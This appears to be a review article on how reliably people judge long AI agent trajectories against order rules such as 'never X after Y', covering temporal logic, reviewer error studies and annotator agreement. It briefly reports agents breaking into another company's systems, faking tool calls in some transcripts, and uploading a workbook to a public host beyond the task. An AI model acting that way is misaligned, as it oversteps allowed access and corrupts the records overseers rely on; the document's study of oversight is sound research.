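# How Reliably People Judge Long AI Agent Trajectories Against Rules About the Order of Events

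## Agent trajectories, order rules and correct verdicts

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions as well as writing text. For each action, such as searching a folder, sending an email, editing a file, running code or making a payment, it calls a piece of software known as a tool. Most agent systems log each run, and researchers call the logged sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results a trajectory. Some call it a trace or transcript.

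People often read trajectories to decide whether the agent broke a rule. Some rules forbid an action outright, while others forbid it only before or after another event. To apply the second kind, the reviewer has to establish which event came first in a record that may run past a hundred steps. The reliability of these judgements matters because organisations rely on human review to catch misbehaving agents, and researchers score automated monitors against human verdicts.

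### What a trajectory contains and who reads it

Each entry in a trajectory, called a step, is a user's request, a reply from the agent, a tool call or its result. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the record as a list of the inputs and outputs of every tool call, together with the state of the tools, such as which customer an order belongs to. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which audits a flight-booking agent, also includes the conversation between agent and user in the record.

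Reviewers make their own mistakes, and the logs they read can also have gaps or be false. The logging software that Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) built for two popular agent systems in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* does not record the destination of a file transfer that the agent makes inside a piece of code. After OpenAI agents broke into systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the evaluation organisation METR examined the records. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents had faked some tool calls in roughly 7% of transcripts, all on a small scale.

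Trajectories are now long. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs for *LongRCA Bench*, with an average of 156 steps per run. Step counts only roughly measure how much there is to read, since one system may log as a single step what another logs as three. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, reports that failed runs averaged 73.1 messages and 65,100 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, so 65,100 tokens is about as much text as a short novel.

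Annotators do much of the reading, labeling trajectories so that researchers can build test sets. Zhang and colleagues employed 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science. The *SearchAuditor* team judged reading whole trajectories too slow, so they had an AI model propose suspicious passages, and annotators then checked, corrected or rejected them. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), on agents in industrial workflows, human reviewers spent about 8 to 12 minutes on each trajectory. A reviewer who spent the same time on a 120-step run would have about four to six seconds per step.

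Users also check finished work, usually with less patience. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about the coding agents they use. The developers oversaw agents in four ways: configuring them in advance, planning with them, watching them run and reviewing their work afterwards. They found agent-written code hard to review, and one of their shortcuts was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This shortcut can miss a rule the agent broke while working, because the code may still pass every test.

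Investigators read trajectories after something has gone wrong, and they may have far more text than they can read. METR and its partner Redwood Research had three people on site at OpenAI for a total of six days, with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Spending ten minutes on each transcript would have taken more than 200 hours and covered only a small fraction of the text. The team used AI agents for most of the analysis, though it described them as often unreliable.

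### Rules about order

An order rule is a rule whose breach depends on which event came first. Three everyday cases show the range:

- An agent that has opened private data may not send messages outside the organisation.
- Nobody may edit a document after a manager has approved it. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) has a banking version, in which a file must stay unchanged once the anti-money-laundering check is done.
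- An agent may not take a payment before the customer confirms.

The rules on private data and on approved documents share the form "never X after Y". Y is the trigger event, such as opening the data. X is the forbidden event, such as sending a message, which is allowed until the trigger occurs. In the payment rule, by contrast, the ban applies from the start and the confirmation lifts it. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives a similar example from retail, where an agent must not ship a product until payment is confirmed.

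Many other rules can be checked without knowing what happened earlier. One example, from Hua and colleagues, is "Never send money to account 183509". The airline policies that Mishra and colleagues wrote include quoting prices only in US dollars and limiting the number of passengers per booking. A reviewer could tell whether a quote or booking complied by looking at it alone.

Checking each step separately does not work for order rules, because each step can be legitimate on its own. For each of four kinds of rule, *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* constructs a run that breaks the rule using only calls that also occur in a compliant run. It follows logically that a guard that inspects one call at a time must miss all four, however clever it is. Kamath and colleagues describe a more natural case, in which a customer asked a shop's agent to arrange the return of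 a digital camera. The agent looked up the order before confirming who the customer was. Such an agent is meant to look up orders, but here it disclosed the details to someone unverified.

To apply a rule about approval, a reviewer has to compare the content of the approval and the action as well as their order. The logging system of Hua and colleagues accepts an approval only if it comes before the action and covers that exact action, with the same tool and the same inputs. Permission to send one email to Alice does not cover a reworded email or a second one.

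### A running example

Suppose a company gives an agent an office task under the rule "never send anything outside the company after opening a client file". The run takes 120 steps, four of which are relevant here.

| Step | What the agent does | Status under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Emails a supplier | Allowed, since the agent has not yet opened a client file |
| 14 | Runs a search, and the preview opens a client file | Trigger event |
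| 71 | Uploads a spreadsheet to an outside file converter | Violation |
| 120 | Reports that the task succeeded | No bearing on the verdict |

The correct verdict is "violation". Steps 9 and 71 are both transfers to an outsider, but only step 71 comes after step 14, where the agent first opens a client file. It doesn't matter whether the spreadsheet contained client data, because the rule covers "anything". In principle, a judge only has to find the first time the agent opens a client file and then look for anything that leaves the company afterwards. This is harder in practice because 56 other steps lie between the two events, and step 14 looks like a search while step 71 looks like a change of file format.

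An agent could plausibly make this upload. Hua and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent that, during training, uploaded a workbook to a public file-hosting service because its collaborators could not open the local copy. The task had called for local files, and the upload produced a public download link. The case involved no order rule, but a reviewer would have had to spot the same kind of step.

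### Scoring a verdict

Scoring a reviewer requires a reference label, the answer that counts as correct for that trajectory. In the running example the label is "violation", which depends on an earlier decision to count a search preview as opening a file. Researchers can get reference labels by planting violations themselves, running a fixed program over the log, or having people decide. Zhang and colleagues used the last method. Where several annotators had labelled the same trajectory, they kept the answers that matched exactly, and two experts went back to the original records to resolve the rest. A final check of 1,200 trajectories removed 60 for ambiguity, invalid labels or weak support.

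Suppose the company has 1,000 trajectories like the one above, and 50 of them contain a violation. The base rate, the share of trajectories with a violation, is 5%. A reviewer reads all 1,000 and flags 40 of the 50 that contain a violation, so the sensitivity, the share of violating trajectories flagged, is 80%. The reviewer passes 855 of the 950 compliant trajectories, so the specificity, the share of compliant trajectories passed, is 90%.

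This reviewer judges 895 of 1,000 trajectories correctly, while a colleague who passes every trajectory without opening it judges 950 correctly. When violations are rare, someone who checks nothing can have higher accuracy than someone who reviews each trajectory, so studies need to report sensitivity and specificity separately.

Sensitivity and specificity can also differ widely. Mishra and colleagues compared an AI judge's verdicts on 207 items with the verdicts two people had agreed on. With the human verdicts as the reference, the judge caught 38 of the 42 violations (90% sensitivity) but passed only 44 of the 165 compliant items (27% specificity).

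Agreement measures how often two reviewers give the same answer. It is much easier to measure than accuracy because it needs no reference label, but reviewers can agree and both be wrong. For example, two reviewers who both mistake step 14 for an ordinary search will both wrongly pass the run. The AI judge in *PROBE* gave the same label on more than 90% of items when the researchers asked it again, but matched the human verdicts on only 39.6%.

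Agreement also looks better when violations are rare. Hua and colleagues compared a panel of three AI models with human reviewers on 30 runs of an office-work benchmark. The panel agreed with the reviewers on 24 runs but found only one of the five violations the reviewers had identified.

If two reviewers give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. The two human annotators in that study initially agreed on 27 of the 30 runs, so their 60 verdicts contained at least three errors and their average accuracy was at most 95%. It could have been much lower, because both annotators may have been wrong on some of the runs where they agreed.

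Yet researchers often use the verdicts annotators agree on as the reference. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers, two annotators gave the same verdict on 210 of 216 trajectories. The researchers then scored an automated evaluator against those 210 and left out the six disputed ones. This is a sensible way to test an evaluator against people, but it cannot reveal mistakes that both annotators made, and the disputed trajectories are probably among the hardest to judge.

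### Where a verdict can go wrong

A reviewer who gets the running example wrong may have gone astray in any of five places.

1. Reading the rule. The reviewer may think that it covers only client data, and clear the upload because the spreadsheet held none. Another may take it to mean that no run should contain both a client file and an outside message, and object to step 9.
2. Noticing the events. The client file appears inside a search result at step 14, and a tired reader sees only a search.
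3. Keeping their order. The reviewer remembers a client file and an email to a supplier, but no longer knows which came first.
4. Weighing the whole. One breach settles the matter under an order rule, however well the other 119 steps went. A reviewer who forms a general impression may let the orderly final stretch outweigh step 71.
5. Knowing the outcome. Step 120 reports success, and the upload seems harmless in that light. Had the spreadsheet turned up on a public website, the same upload might look reckless.

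Some of these errors make reviewers miss violations and others make them report false ones, so two errors can cancel out. A reviewer who overlooks step 71 but wrongly objects to step 9 will still answer "violation" and be scored as correct. Asking the reviewer to name the two steps that broke the rule would reveal mistakes that the verdict alone does not.

### What researchers have measured directly

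No published study appears to have given people long agent trajectories with known breaches of an order rule and counted how many they caught. The nearest human data come from *PROBE*. Two of the researchers labelled four policies by hand, including an order rule that the agent must get explicit confirmation before it changes a booking. They disagreed on one of 208 items across all four policies. But the conversations had at most eight turns, and the annotators were judging policies from their own study. The agent also rarely changed a booking, and a fixed check of the logs found no breach of the confirmation rule. The result suggests that people can apply such a rule consistently to a short exchange, but it doesn't show how often they would notice a breach.

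Alamdari and colleagues directly tested how the distance between events affects AI judges. They generated artificial sequences of events and asked language models whether one event had occurred at some point after another, with gaps of 1 to 1,000 steps between the two. Smaller models began to lose accuracy at a gap of about ten steps and fell to near chance. The strongest models they tested stayed accurate on this simple question, but their accuracy declined with distance when the rule was more complex. People may well tire or forget over such gaps, but they won't necessarily fail at the same point or for the same reason as the models.

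How reliably people make these judgments has to be inferred from studies of similar tasks. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) asked people whether particular sequences satisfied formulas in temporal logic, which bears on how they read a rule. *Understanding Declare models* (Haisjackl, Barba and colleagues, 2014) studied how people make sense of business processes described by constraints instead of a fixed sequence of activities. For noticing events, remembering their order, weighing a long series and judging when the outcome is known, the closest evidence comes from psychology experiments and from other professions that review long records. These tasks can show that an error exists and which direction it tends to take, but its size over a 120-step agent log can only be estimated.

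## What "never X after Y" means and how people misread it

A reviewer who misunderstands the rule will reach wrong verdicts however carefully they read the log. Even people trained in logic regularly make mistakes with rules like "never X after Y", though they look simple. A real log can also contain events where the everyday wording leaves it unclear whether the rule was broken.

### The rule in words and in logic

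Computer scientists write order rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about sequences that Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977. With Y as the trigger event and X as the forbidden event, "never X after Y" becomes:

G(Y → G ¬X)

- G stands for "globally" and means "at this step and at every later one".
- The arrow means "if ... then".
- The sign ¬ means "not".

The whole formula means that at every step, if Y happens, then X does not happen at that step or any later one. The outer G applies the rule at every step, and the inner G extends the ban on X to all later steps. Textbooks usually write LTL's "at the next step" operator as X, but the formulas below write it as "next" to avoid confusion with the forbidden event.

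A run breaks the rule if any X follows any Y. Comparing the last X with the first Y is enough to check this. If the last X comes later, those two events are themselves a violation. If it comes earlier, every X comes before every Y, so there is no violation. In the running example, the first Y is step 14 and the last X is step 71, so the run breaks the rule.

Picking the wrong occurrence of Y can reverse the verdict. Suppose the agent opened another client file at step 90. A reviewer who noticed only that opening would think the upload came first and pass the run. Someone who noticed only the opening at step 14 would correctly flag it. Passing a run also takes more work than flagging it. Steps 14 and 71 are enough to prove a violation, but to rule one out, a reviewer would have to be sure that step 14 was the first opening and that none of the 106 steps after it sent anything out.

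Once an agent breaks a "never X after Y" rule, nothing it does later can repair the breach. *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019) describes four states that a rule can be in while a system is still running: satisfied or violated, either temporarily or permanently. A "never X after Y" rule starts out temporarily satisfied and becomes permanently violated as soon as X follows Y. By contrast, a rule such as "after opening a client file, notify the client" is temporarily violated from the opening until the notification, and the agent can still comply. A reviewer who thinks of "never X after Y" rules in the same way may accept a later deletion or apology as a remedy.

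### Rules that sound similar

Small changes in wording produce rules that need different checks. The table also uses the symbol W for "weak until". "A W B" means that A holds at every step until B happens, or for the whole run if B never happens.

| Rule | Formula | A run breaks it when |
|---|---|---|
| Never X after Y | G(Y → G ¬X) | the last X comes later than the first Y |
| No X before Y | ¬X W Y | the first X comes earlier than the first Y, or X happens and Y never does |
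| No X after Y until Z | G(Y → (¬X W Z)) | some X follows a Y with no Z in between |
| Never X after Y for the same client | G(Y(c) → G ¬X(c)), for each client c | for at least one client, the last X comes later than the first Y |

The payment rule has the form "no X before Y", which leaves open what happens if the customer never confirms. *Events in Property Patterns* (Chechik and Păun, 1999) extends a well-known catalogue of rule patterns, and its formula for "before" applies only if Y occurs. Under that formula, an agent that charged a customer who never confirmed would not have broken the rule. A company would presumably want the stricter version in the table.

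In "no X after Y until Z", a third event lifts the ban. Suppose that at step 40 a manager clears the agent to send things out again. The upload at step 71 is then allowed, unless the agent opened another client file between steps 40 and 71. The reviewer can no longer just compare the first Y with the last X, and has to find the most recent opening or clearance before each transfer and check which it was. "Between Y and Z" sounds like the same rule, but in the catalogue that Chechik and Păun use, a "between" rule applies only if Z eventually happens. An agent that never received clearance could then open a client file and send out anything without breaking the rule.

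A rule that applies to each client separately gives the reviewer more to track. Suppose the agent opens client A's file at step 14, sends client B's invoice to an outside accountant at step 71 and opens client B's file at step 90. This breaks the rule "never send anything outside after opening a client file" but not "never send a client's data outside after opening that client's file", because the agent sent B's data before opening B's file. With twenty clients, the reviewer has to track twenty first openings and work out whose data each transfer contained.

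### Hard cases

All these formulas assume that each event happens at one definite step in a single sequence. Five kinds of case fit that assumption poorly, and in each the verdict depends on the rule's wording.

| Case | Wording that makes it a violation | Wording that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| One script opens a client file and sends an email in the same step | "from the step in which it opens a client file" | "in any step after the one in which it opens a client file" |
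| An upload starts before the opening and finishes after it | "no transfer may be in progress" | "must not start a transfer" |
| The agent tries to upload a file and the upload fails | "must not try to send" | "no data may leave the company" |
| The agent closes the client file and then sends an email | "once it has opened a client file" | "while a client file is open" |
| One sub-agent opens the file and another sends the email | "no agent in the run may send" | "an agent that has opened a client file may not send" |

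If X and Y happen in the same step, the formula G(Y → G ¬X) counts a violation, because G includes the present step. That may be unfair to the agent when the log records a whole script as one step, since the script may have sent the email before it opened the file. Only someone who reads the script can tell.

An author who wants to exempt such steps can write G(Y → next G ¬X), but "next" causes two problems. If it requires a next step to exist, an agent that opens a client file in its very last step breaks the rule just because the run ended. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, distinguish this strong "next" from a weak one that doesn't require another step, and the order rule needs the weak one. The verdict can also change if the log records the script twice, because the opening in the first copy then comes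 before the email in the second, and an exempt run becomes a violation. The formula without "next" gives the same verdict whether the script is logged once or twice.

Specialists also have trouble with simultaneous events. Chechik and Păun work through a ban that applies between two events, and they correct their first attempt three times before it properly handles events that happen at the same moment.

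"Never X after Y" is ambiguous when X starts before Y and finishes after it. Suppose an agent starts an upload at step 12 and opens a client file at step 14, and the upload finishes at step 16. The agent has broken a rule against having a transfer in progress after opening a client file, but not a rule against starting one. "Never send after opening a client file" could mean either. Chechik and Păun give separate formulas for the two.

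When an agent tries a forbidden action and fails, a reviewer can usually see both the attempt and the failure in the log. Whether the failed attempt matters depends on the purpose of the rule. A failed upload does no harm if the rule is meant to keep data inside the company, but it is as worrying as a successful one if the rule is meant to find agents that try to send data out. An error message also does not prove that no data left the company, since a connection can time out after the data has arrived.

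Under "never X after Y", undoing Y does not lift the ban. If Y is opening a client file, G(Y → G ¬X) still forbids X after the file is closed. "Never X while a client file is open" corresponds to G(Y → ¬X), which drops the inner G and uses Y to mean that a client file is open. This wording could permit the leak that the rule was meant to prevent, because an agent that has closed a file may still have its contents in the text it is working from.

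When sub-agents run in parallel, the rule has to specify both whom the ban binds and how to treat the order of events in separate logs. LTL assumes a single sequence of events. If two sub-agents keep their own logs and their clocks disagree, it may be impossible to tell which event came first. A message between them can help. If the first sub-agent reports what it found in a file and the second replies before uploading anything, the upload came after the file was read. Without such a message, whoever writes the rule has to decide whether an unknown order counts as a violation.

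### How well people apply temporal rules

The closest experimental match to a reviewer's task is part of *Little Tricky Logic*, a study of how people understand LTL (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022). The study had four rounds over two years. In the first, 90 students on a logic course wrote and answered questions, which the team used to design a test. Another 57 students from the following year's course then took the test, followed by 29 researchers who had used LTL before and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

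In one part of the test, participants saw a formula and a sequence of five states, the last of which repeated forever. Each state showed which of three coloured lights were on or, in the final round, which features of a toy locomotive were on. Participants judged whether the sequence satisfied the formula, answering yes or no. They made 728 judgements across the last three rounds, and the researchers running the study matched 82 wrong answers, about 11% of the total, to a specific misconception. Participants who were themselves researchers gave only four of those wrong answers in 116 judgements.

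The operator "until" accounted for 51 of the 82. In LTL, "x until y" requires y to happen eventually, and people overlooked this in 40 answers. In the other 11, they assumed that x must stop when y starts, which LTL does not require. Both readings are natural in English. In *Little Tricky Logic*, half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who reasoned aloud made the first mistake.

This mistake is easy to make, even in print. Czepa and colleagues give a formula with "until" as the correct version of the sentence "activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened". Under their article's definition of "until", a run in which neither activity happens breaks the formula but obeys the sentence. For the payment rule, such a formula would flag an agent that took no money from a customer who never confirmed. The basic order rule contains no "until", so this error mainly affects the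 "before" and "until Z" variants.

Participants found translation much harder than judging sequences. When translating English sentences into formulas, the 57 students got 47% of their answers wrong, the researchers 28%, and the students who reasoned aloud 47%. When translating formulas into English, the error rates were 23%, 15% and 24%.

The most common error in writing formulas was to leave out a G. One example from Greenman and colleagues is writing the order rule, G(x → G y), without its inner G, as G(x → y). In the running example, the shortened formula forbids sending something out only in the same step as opening a client file, so the run passes because no step does both.

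Readers also make the reverse mistake and assume a G that isn't there. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a teaching website where roughly 254 users had answered 2,261 questions. About 23% of the answers were wrong, and the largest group of errors, 29%, came from assuming a G that the formula did not contain, for example expecting G(x → y) to behave like G(x → G y). The site picks questions that target each learner's weak points, so 23% is not a general error rate. If an author leaves out the G and a colleague checking the formula mentally puts it back, both can be satisfied with a rule that a program would apply quite differently.

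*Little Tricky Logic* also reports an error about the first occurrence of an event. Asked for a formula saying that the red light is on in exactly one state, some participants wrote that at some point the light is on and then stays off. This also allows the light to have been on earlier. Four of the researchers' answers contained the error, and Greenman and colleagues think these participants expected "at some point" to pick out the first time. A log reviewer makes a similar mistake by checking only what follows one opening of a client file when there was an earlier one.

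LTL normally describes sequences that never end, but an agent's log ends. The 2024 study by Greenman and colleagues covered both infinite and finite sequences and collected more than 3,000 answers in five rounds of testing. Error rates for judging sequences ranged from 2% to 27%. The lowest rate came from students who had attended lectures on the logic and taken an earlier test, and the highest from students who had only a textbook. Researchers at a symposium on the logic of finite sequences had an error rate of 8%. Between 21% and 66% of the formulas people wrote were wrong, including 34% of the symposium group's. The groups answered different questions, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but every group made fewer errors judging sequences than writing formulas.

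The results for judging sequences are the most relevant to log review and also the most encouraging. However, they involve symbols that a reviewer working from an English rule would never see, and the sequences were only a few states long and fully visible at once. These studies therefore give some idea of how often people misunderstand a rule when there is almost nothing to overlook. People reviewing a 120-step log would make other errors as well.

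### A lean towards approval

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) set a harder task in *STL* and got much worse results. They recruited 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Participants saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a set of rules for the blue team's movements. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can handle numbers and time limits. Participants had to choose one of three answers: every plan that obeyed the rules would win the game (the rules were "valid"), no plan could obey them, or some plans that obeyed them would lose.

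Each person judged 30 cases. Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing evenly among the three answers would have scored about 33%, but answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

Participants leaned towards "valid". They gave significantly more right answers than wrong ones on valid specifications (effect size 0.82), but more wrong answers than right ones on specifications that allowed blue to lose (effect size −1.12). These effect sizes are in standard deviations, and anything above 0.8 in either direction is usually considered large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

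Participants were only slightly more confident when they were right (an effect size of 0.09), so their confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Those familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but their confidence was high and did not differ between right and wrong answers. Showing the specifications as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English text.

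The 45% figure does not apply to log review, because these participants had to consider every plan the rules would allow, while a log reviewer judges a single recorded run. Checking one run against a rule is a much smaller problem, and people in the *Little Tricky Logic* study did far better at it.

People may lean towards approval more generally. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed the yes-or-no judgements from *Little Tricky Logic*, they found that people had more trouble with sequences that violated the formula than with those that satisfied it. The questions themselves probably explain part of this, since anyone who forgets that "until" requires the second event to happen will accept sequences that should fail. If log reviewers share this tendency, they will miss violations more often than they raise false alarms, and missed violations are the more dangerous error for oversight.

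### Plain English and fixed patterns

Reviewers normally work from rules in English, and a fixed set of sentence patterns is one way to make English more precise. In the notation that Czepa and colleagues tested, the order rule becomes "after Y [X never occurs]", so whoever writes the rule doesn't need the two G ("always") operators that temporal logic uses.

Patterns do seem easier than raw logic. *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic* (Czepa and Zdun, 2020) reports two controlled experiments that randomly assigned a total of 216 participants to one of three notations. People understood existing rules best as patterns, next best in a language for querying streams of events, and worst in linear temporal logic (LTL). In the 2019 experiment, Czepa and colleagues asked 215 students to write compliance rules. Patterns again produced the most correct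 results overall, though the more advanced students did about equally well with the event language.

Patterns are easier than LTL but not necessarily unambiguous. In *Systematic adaptation and investigation of the understandability of a formal pattern language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues (2024) tested a restricted form of English for engineering requirements, in which every sentence has a fixed logical meaning. In their first experiment, 36 people, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers, each answered 68 yes-or-no questions about whether timing diagrams satisfied such sentences. The 26 people with no training in the language were right 75% of the time and the ten with some training 79%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experience with formal logic predicted success much better than training in the language did.

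The researchers had deliberately chosen many awkward cases, so these figures understate how well people cope with ordinary ones. Several of the awkward cases resemble problems that a log reviewer would meet:

- **"Afterwards".** In this language, "then S holds afterwards" means that S must hold directly after the trigger. Depending on the question, only 42% to 53% of participants read it that way. A reviewer could have the opposite trouble with an order rule, taking "after opening a client file" to mean "straight after" and seeing no connection with an upload 57 steps later.
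- **Events at the same moment.** One sentence had the form "if R holds, then S previously held". On a diagram where everything relevant happened at once, 53% answered correctly, about what coin-flipping would achieve.
- **One-way rules.** "If R holds, then S holds as well" says nothing about times when S holds without R, but 36% of participants saw such a case as a violation. The reviewer who objects to the supplier email at step 9 is making a related mistake.

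A second experiment tested whether better wording would help. Of its 163 participants, mainly students, 90 read the original sentences and 73 read a version with ten of the 17 patterns reworded. Accuracy was 76% with the original wording and 80% with the new wording, but on some questions it changed much more, in both directions. In one pattern the researchers replaced "afterwards" with "immediately", and correct answers to one question rose from 16% to 83%, while correct answers to another question about the same pattern fell from 86% to 61%. Henkel and colleagues explain that "immediately" made it unclear whether S had to begin when R began or only once R had lasted long enough.

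Neither experiment tested "after", "before" or "until" as limits on when a rule applies, so how well people understand "after Y, X never occurs" in this language has not been measured. An online study led by Shahar Maoz at Tel Aviv University may help answer the related question of which aids make LTL formulas easier to understand. Participants with a background in formal methods answer nine comprehension questions, but the results do not appear to have been published yet.

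### Misread rules and unclear rules

When two reviewers disagree about a run, one of them may have misread a clear rule, or the rule may be unclear about that case. In the running example, a reviewer who says the upload was allowed because the spreadsheet held no client data has misread the rule, while one who doesn't count a search preview as opening a file has a reasonable point.

Researchers who score answers against a formula face the same problem. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman and colleagues used a separate category for formulas that were wrong by the answer key but right for another sensible reading of the question. For example, they meant "Blue will turn on" to say that the blue light would be on now or later, but some students took it to mean that the light was off and would come on. In the second round, 18 answers fell into this category, roughly 13% of all the wrong formulas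 students wrote. After the researchers clarified some questions, only one such answer appeared in the next two rounds. Those rounds were smaller and involved different people, so the rewording may not fully explain the drop.

Ambiguity also causes trouble for software that translates requirements into LTL. *LTLGuard* (2026), which uses small language models for this task, produced formulas that differed from the expected ones on a set of ambiguous requirements. When a sentence has two sensible readings, such a mismatch is weak evidence of a poor translation. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that people without formal training find it difficult to judge whether a formula matches the intended meaning, and has language models add a short explanation linking each part of the formula to the original sentence.

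A company could separate the two causes with a few very short test logs. In some, the agent would open a client file at step 2 and email an outsider at step 4, or do the same things in reverse order. Any sensible wording of the rule should give the same verdict on each of these plain logs. The others would each contain one hard case, such as a failed upload or a file that the agent has already closed. Reviewers who get the plain logs wrong have either misread the rule or made a careless mistake, and asking them to explain their answer would show which. If reviewers agree on the plain logs but split on the failed upload, the rule's author needs to rewrite it.

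Training can help someone who has misread a clear rule, but it can't tell a reviewer whether a search preview counts as opening a file if the rule doesn't say. If the company waits to decide until the reviews are in, it will record a gap in its own rule as an error by the reviewer.

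## How far reviewers of agent trajectories agree

Two reviewers who read a rule the same way can still disagree about whether a run broke it. Researchers who build test sets for AI agents often have several people label the same trajectories, and in 2026 several teams reported how often the labels matched. Annotators mostly agreed when they judged a whole run. They agreed less often on the kind of fault, and on long runs they often disagreed about which step caused the failure.

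### Verdicts on a whole run

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 runs in which AI agents operated apps on Android phones. Nine graduate students judged whether the agent had completed its task. They could play the run back as a video, step through the screenshots and read the agent's reasoning. Two to four students labelled each run, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time on average. They then discussed the disputed runs and settled on a final label for each. Since 52.8% of the runs were successes, the students could not have agreed this often just by giving nearly every run the same label.

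Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, studied agents that use a desktop computer for tasks averaging about 60 steps. A run counted as complete only if it met every requirement listed for its task. Ten graduate students in AI labelled the runs, and for three of the agents, a second student independently labelled 30% of the runs. For these agents, the two students agreed on whether the task was complete in 97.7%, 89.2% and 98.6% of cases. The students also marked the step where each failed run went wrong, but these percentages don't measure agreement on that step.

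The two annotators in *LPS-Bench* had a task closer to checking a rule, and they agreed on 210 of 216 runs (97%). They labelled each run as safe, unsafe or failed for technical reasons, without seeing the AI evaluator's verdict. One of the benchmark's nine kinds of risk is carrying out dependent subtasks in the wrong order, but the agreement figure covers all nine together.

Each case also came with its own written criterion, which told these annotators what to look for. In one case, a user asks the agent to book theatre tickets for "the product leads". The criterion requires the agent to notice before booking that it has no list of names and that the office has several accounts. By contrast, a reviewer applying the rule "never send anything outside after opening a client file" has to work out which steps in the run might count as opening a file or sending something.

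### Correcting for chance

Reviewers will agree on some runs by chance, and on most runs if violations are rare. Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 runs and each flags three, but only one run is flagged by both. They agree on 96 of the 100 runs, but on only one of the five that at least one of them flagged.

| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer passes |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 1 | 2 |
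| First reviewer passes | 2 | 95 |

They agree on 96 runs. But if each had picked three runs at random, they would still have agreed on about 94, since 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.9418. Cohen's κ (kappa) measures how far the reviewers got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.96 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418), or about 0.31. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. κ is low here because, of the five runs that at least one reviewer flagged, both flagged only one.

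In the desktop study, κ and raw agreement rank two of the agents differently. Hu and colleagues report κ values of 0.88, 0.77 and 0.86 for the three agents. The agent with the highest raw agreement, 98.6%, had a slightly lower κ than the one with 97.7%. The agent with the highest raw agreement completed only about 5% of its tasks, so two people who each called 5% of its runs complete at random would agree about 90% of the time. For the phone runs, κ would be about 0.77 if the share of runs the students called successful was close to the share in the final labels.

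Matching totals are even weaker evidence of agreement. When Hu and colleagues compared an AI judge with human judges on 245 runs, the AI passed 29 and so did the humans, but only 22 of those runs were the same.

κ also depends on how common violations are, which makes it hard to compare between test sets. Take two reviewers who each have 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity and whose mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 90.5% of runs whatever the base rate. If half of the runs contain violations, their κ is 0.81, but if 5% do, it falls to 0.45. A low κ for rare violations therefore does not prove that the reviewers were careless.

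### Naming the kind of fault

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a safety benchmark of 1,000 artificially generated runs, which are short, averaging nine turns. Each unsafe run is also labelled with the source of the risk, what the agent did wrong (the "failure mode") and the resulting harm. To test these labels, three graduate students with a background in agent safety independently labelled 50 unsafe runs. On average, they matched the benchmark's final label 84.7% of the time for the source of the risk, and equally often for the harm. For the failure mode, the three students matched it 70%, 60% and 72% of the time.

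These percentages compare each student with the final label, so they do not show how often the students agreed with one another. They may also depend as much on the categories as on the students, because some of the 14 failure modes overlap. The upload in the running example could count as disclosing information without authorisation or as departing from a required procedure, a category that includes doing steps in the wrong order. Annotators are instructed to pick the label most central to the chain of events, but two people could both catch the breach and still label it differently.

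When Li and colleagues had five reviewers check the whole benchmark, they changed only five of the 1,000 safe-or-unsafe labels. But they changed 165 of the more detailed labels, affecting about a quarter of the unsafe runs. The reviewers were checking existing labels, and accepting a reasonable label is easier than arriving at the same one independently, so the five changes are not good evidence that people working from scratch would agree on 995 of the 1,000 runs.

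People also disagree when there is very little to read. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, cut agent runs off at a risky moment and had AI models write the next thought and action. Three people independently labelled a total of 243 of these continuations, each for one of three questions:

| Question | Samples | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the action safe? | 84 | 88.9% | 0.76 |
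| Which of six kinds of response is it? | 77 | 78.4% | 0.73 |
| How far does the agent's reasoning recognise the risk, on a four-level scale? | 82 | 63.8% | 0.51 |

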